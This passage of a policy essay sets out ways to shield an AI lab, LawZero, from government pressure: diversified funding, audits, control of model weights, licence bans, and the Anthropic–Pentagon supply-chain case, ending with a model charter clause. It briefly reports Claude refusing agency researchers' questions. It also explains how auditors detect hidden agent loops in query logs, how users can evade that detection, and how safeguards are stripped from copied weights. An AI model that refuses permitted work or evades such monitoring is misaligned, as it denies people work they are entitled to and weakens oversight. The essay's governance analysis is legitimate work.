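| One state leaves LawZero | About 43% |
| Both states leave LawZero | About 86% |
| The Turing Institute loses its core grant | About 44% |
| CERN loses its largest contributor | About 20% |

The Turing's £20 million core grant was 44 per cent of its £45 million income in the year to March 2024. LawZero depends on each of the states that fund it for about the same share. But most of the Turing's other income also came from the British government, so the same ministers could threaten far more than 44 per cent of its income. Canadian ministers cannot withhold the money LawZero receives from Germany.

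How much this helps LawZero depends on whether the two governments decide independently. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of not renewing. The chance of losing both is 4 per cent if they decide independently and 20 per cent if they always make the same decision, although the chance of losing at least one is higher with independent decisions, at 36 per cent against 20. Canada and Germany work through a joint Sovereign Technology Alliance, which the Government of Canada presents as a way to reduce "strategic technology dependencies", so they could easily have the same reasons for leaving. A third funder with different reasons for paying, such as a health charity, would add more protection than another ally with the same industrial policy.

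A laboratory needs at least five funders if none is to provide more than a fifth of its income. It should also stagger their grants. If five states each pay C$14 million a year on five-year terms, and one term ends every year, only a fifth of the income comes up for renewal each year. By contrast, LawZero's two public grants would both end in 2031 if they began now and ran for five years.

Staggering weakens the influence of money by giving a laboratory time, and a reserve gives it more. LawZero would need C$60 million, a fifth of the total public commitment, to replace one state's payments for two years. The funding agreement could also make it expensive for a government to change its mind. For example, if Canada tried to impose new conditions after two of the five years, its remaining C$90 million could become due immediately, with no conditions attached.

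A multi-year funding promise still gives limited protection. In Canada, payments under a federal funding agreement normally depend on Parliament voting the money each year, and a legislature can pass a law to cancel a penalty it wants to avoid. Having many funders also creates administrative work, because each government may want its own reports and an office in its capital. The laboratory could end up doing a little of what each funder wants.

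An endowment avoids the need for renewal. At a typical spending rate of 4 per cent a year, C$300 million would provide C$12 million annually, enough for 60 employees at C$200,000 each but no large computers. Supporting the whole C$70 million budget would take C$1.75 billion. But LawZero had only about 40 employees in the summer of 2026, and an endowment of C$200 million would pay that many indefinitely. The two governments could have endowed the existing staff and had C$100 million left for computing. LawZero would then have been much smaller and perhaps unable to train a competitive model, but it could have refused almost any request.

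Governments dislike endowments because they lose control of the money. Canada tried something similar from 1997, when it began paying independent foundations in advance, including one that buys research equipment. By 2005 it had paid them about C$9 billion, and the auditor general complained that Parliament could not properly oversee how they used it. Her complaint was reasonable, and it applies even more to an endowed AI laboratory. If its trustees decided to build agents, no funder could stop them by withholding a grant. Such a laboratory therefore needs a binding limit on its purpose more than one funded by annual grants does.

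### Audits and control of the model

An independent technical audit would check whether the laboratory's systems still pass the three tests. The auditors would need to see the training records, the software around each model, the list of tools it can use and the logs of its queries. They would make it much harder for anyone to change the product quietly, but they could not stop a minister from pressing the laboratory through money, appointments or legal direction.

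Auditing the laboratory is easier than auditing its customers. Suppose 2,000 organisations use a predictor and ten of them have secretly put it in an agent loop. An auditor who inspects 100 at random has about a 60 per cent chance of missing all ten, and would have to inspect more than 500 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Query logs are a better place to look, because an agent loop often sends queries seconds apart, each containing the result of an action that an earlier answer recommended. But reading the logs exposes customers' private work, and a patient user can disguise the pattern.

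A laboratory or ministry that chooses and pays the auditor can choose a lenient one. The outside guardian of the purpose lock could appoint the auditor instead, with several years' fees set aside in advance. This would not give the auditor access to classified buildings, where the most important breach would probably take place.

The laboratory can keep logs only if it controls its model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and build whatever they like around it. If the laboratory keeps the weights on its own computers and answers queries through an online service, it can cut off a user who breaks the rules. This also stops a government from repurposing the model without asking, as it could if the weights were published.

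A government with legal power over the computers could still demand the model's weights. LawZero plans to put its computing site in Canada, so a Canadian order could reach it. The laboratory could encrypt the stored weights and split the key among custodians in three countries, so that any two custodians could unlock them together. No government could then unlock the stored copy by ordering a single custodian to hand over a share of the key. But the computers must decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever seizes a running machine may be able to copy them. A customer can also train an imitation on the model's answers without access to the weights.

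A laboratory's articles can help determine who receives its model weights if it closes. Under the Canadian statute, a nonprofit that raises money from the public or receives government grants must generally leave its remaining property to bodies that can issue tax receipts for donations, which include charities and the federal government. A ministry that forced LawZero to close could therefore lawfully receive its models, unless the articles named another recipient with the same limits on agents and military work.

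Keeping the weights private hinders science because outside researchers cannot examine the model fully. The laboratory could publish its methods and let approved researchers study the weights on its premises, but that is much less open than letting anyone download them.

### Licence terms and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A licence can forbid users to run a model in an agent loop or use it in weapons. The ban works only if the laboratory discovers a breach, has a legal remedy and is willing to use it. Meta's Llama models show how each condition can fail. Their licence prohibited military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. Meta could do little about it. Days later, Meta announced that it was exempting American national security agencies and their contractors from the ban.

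Governments also have legal privileges that ordinary customers lack. If the US government uses a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission, federal law lets the owner sue for compensation but not obtain a court order to stop the use. A laboratory that relied on copyright to keep its model out of an American weapons programme might therefore win compensation, but it could not use copyright to make the programme stop using the model.

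Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, signed a US$200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

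The limit on autonomous weapons concerned military agents, while the limit on surveillance also covered work a predictor could do, such as estimating from phone records who is likely to join a protest. Anthropic was not asking for a civil clause, and Claude was already running on classified military systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

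In February 2026 Anthropic rejected a request from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to remove the limits. On 3 March he designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. It lost its military contracts, and other contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts and got conflicting results. In August a federal judge in California struck it down under a procurement law that focuses on risk from an "adversary". The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.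 That Act covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority decided that the supplier need not have hostile intentions.

The majority's reasons matter for any laboratory that wants its AI to refuse certain tasks. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence the majority relied on: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson,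 would have required malicious intent.

The court also found that the Pentagon had skipped legally required procedures but that the error was harmless. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy. That finding offers limited reassurance, because it means that refusing the term was enough to lead to the designation.

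Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then, and both the California injunction and the designation upheld in Washington remained in force.

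Anthropic kept the limits in its terms, but the Pentagon punished it for them, and Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business. It could afford the loss, as its stock market listing in November 2026 raised US$81.3 billion, more than 300 times what Canada and Germany have committed to LawZero. A laboratory whose budget depended on the government it had offended would be in a much weaker position.

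The dispute also suggests that a complete ban on military work is easier to defend than a partial one. The Pentagon's best argument was that it relied on a model that might refuse during an operation. A laboratory that never supplied the armed forces would not create that reliance. Governments may still resent the ban, but they would find it harder to call the laboratory a danger to troops.

LawZero would not be entirely safe from a similar designation, because it wants to attach its guardrail to other companies' models, and some of those companies work for the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The Pentagon could apply the same reasoning to a foreign guardrail that blocked a lawful military action, and order contractors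 to remove it from defence systems.

### Making ministers give orders in public

Under a notice rule, ministers can still give a laboratory instructions, but they must publish each one and so take responsibility for it.

Canada already has a strong example in its central bank. If the finance minister and the governor of the Bank of Canada cannot agree on monetary policy, the minister can issue a written directive. The directive must be specific and apply for a stated period, and the minister must publish it and present it to Parliament. Canada adopted this rule in 1967, after a bitter dispute between an earlier government and governor. No minister has used it, because the prospect of a public fight, and probably the governor's resignation, has deterred them.

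The same rule would protect an AI laboratory less, because financial markets react within minutes when a government overrules its central bank, but few voters would notice that a research institute had started building agents. A minister can also direct ARIA on national security grounds without publishing the direction, and a government would probably insist on a similar exception for any laboratory whose work might matter in a war.

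A better rule would let the government keep an order's contents secret, but not its existence. The minister would have to announce within 30 days that an order existed, which part of the mandate it affected and when it would expire. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could read the rest. Some technology companies already disclose the existence of secret orders indirectly, by regularly publishing a statement that they have received none and stopping once they receive one. Courts have rarely ruled on whether a government can force a company to keep publishing such a statement when it is no longer true.

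The rule must also cover letters, grant conditions and requests for new leaders. Kyle's letter to the Turing Institute had no legal force, so a rule limited to formal directions would not have covered it. No rule will cover informal conversations, but a director who wants to refuse can at least ask the minister to put the request in writing.

### A model clause and four requests

A laboratory could combine most of these protections in a short clause in its charter and repeat it in every funding agreement:

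1. The Laboratory builds systems that answer, predict or explain. It does not build, run or supply a system that selects actions and carries them out without a person deciding on each one. This limit covers the model and everything connected to it.
2. The Laboratory may supply a guardrail that only permits or blocks actions proposed by someone else's agent. It may also run agents in sealed safety tests that the independent auditor has approved.
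3. The Laboratory does no work for military or intelligence requirements.
4. The Laboratory keeps control of its model weights. Every licence applies paragraphs 1 to 3 to the user, and the Laboratory cuts off users who break them.
5. If the law compels the Laboratory to depart from this clause, it does only what the law requires. It informs the guardian and the public as fully as the law allows, and it returns to the clause when the order ends.
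6. A change to this clause needs four-fifths of the members and the written consent of the guardian, whom no funder may appoint.

The limits on agents and on military work are in separate paragraphs because a funder might accept one and reject the other. The table shows how the clause would apply to four requests.

| Request | Agent? | Military or intelligence work? | Laboratory's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
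| Rank intercepted messages for an intelligence agency | No | Yes | No |
| Provide the planning model for a partner's office agent | Yes | No | No, but it may supply a guardrail |
| Build an agent to run a drug laboratory | Yes | No | No, but it may supply predictions |
| Obey an order to give the armed forces a model | Depends on the order | Yes | Only as far as the law requires |

The intelligence agency might use a model to score 100,000 messages a day by the probability that they concern an attack, and have analysts read the top 200. Paragraph 1 allows this because the model takes no action, although its ranking determines which 99,800 messages go unread. Only paragraph 3 prohibits this use, but it may also prohibit some work that LawZero wants to do. Canada's national cyber security centre, which helps hospitals and companies defend their computers, is part of the country's signals intelligence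 agency. The laboratory could publish defensive tools for everyone, but it could not build one to the centre's requirements unless the drafters added an exception. A defence ministry would soon ask how far that exception extended.

The partner's request is difficult because a guardrail that also estimates benefits can slowly become a planner. Paragraph 2 prevents this by allowing the guardrail only to permit or block proposals. The partner can submit 50 proposals and learn that 30 are safe enough, but its own system must determine which of those will accomplish the task. The partner will rightly complain that a bare refusal is unhelpful. A human engineer at the laboratory could explain a pattern of refusals without feeding that explanation into the agent.

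The clause's drawbacks are greatest for the drug laboratory, because its work is civilian and potentially valuable. Suppose its robots can run 96 experiments overnight. Under the clause, a predictor may propose all 96, but a chemist must decide on each one before the robots start. At one minute each, that takes just over an hour and a half, which is tolerable. If the robots could run 96 experiments every hour, the chemist could not keep up, and managers would press for approval in batches. The auditor could then check how long people spend on each decision and how often they reject a proposal. A chemist who had approved 10,000 proposals in a row would probably not be making real decisions. The laboratory would have to slow the robots down or let someone else automate the work.

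A compulsory order is different because no charter can override a valid statute. Suppose Canada ordered LawZero to give its armed forces a model for use in drone software. Paragraph 5 would stop the managers from offering more than the order required, such as engineers to adapt the model or an improved version the following year. It would also require them to return to the mandate when the order expired, rather than keep the armed forces as a customer. If the law allowed it, they would tell the public about the order, and Germany could then decide whether to keep funding LawZero.

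The government might keep its copy of the model after the order expired, and the laboratory could not make it delete the copy. The order would have to require deletion, and only a court or a parliamentary committee with access to the military's computers could check that the copy had been deleted.
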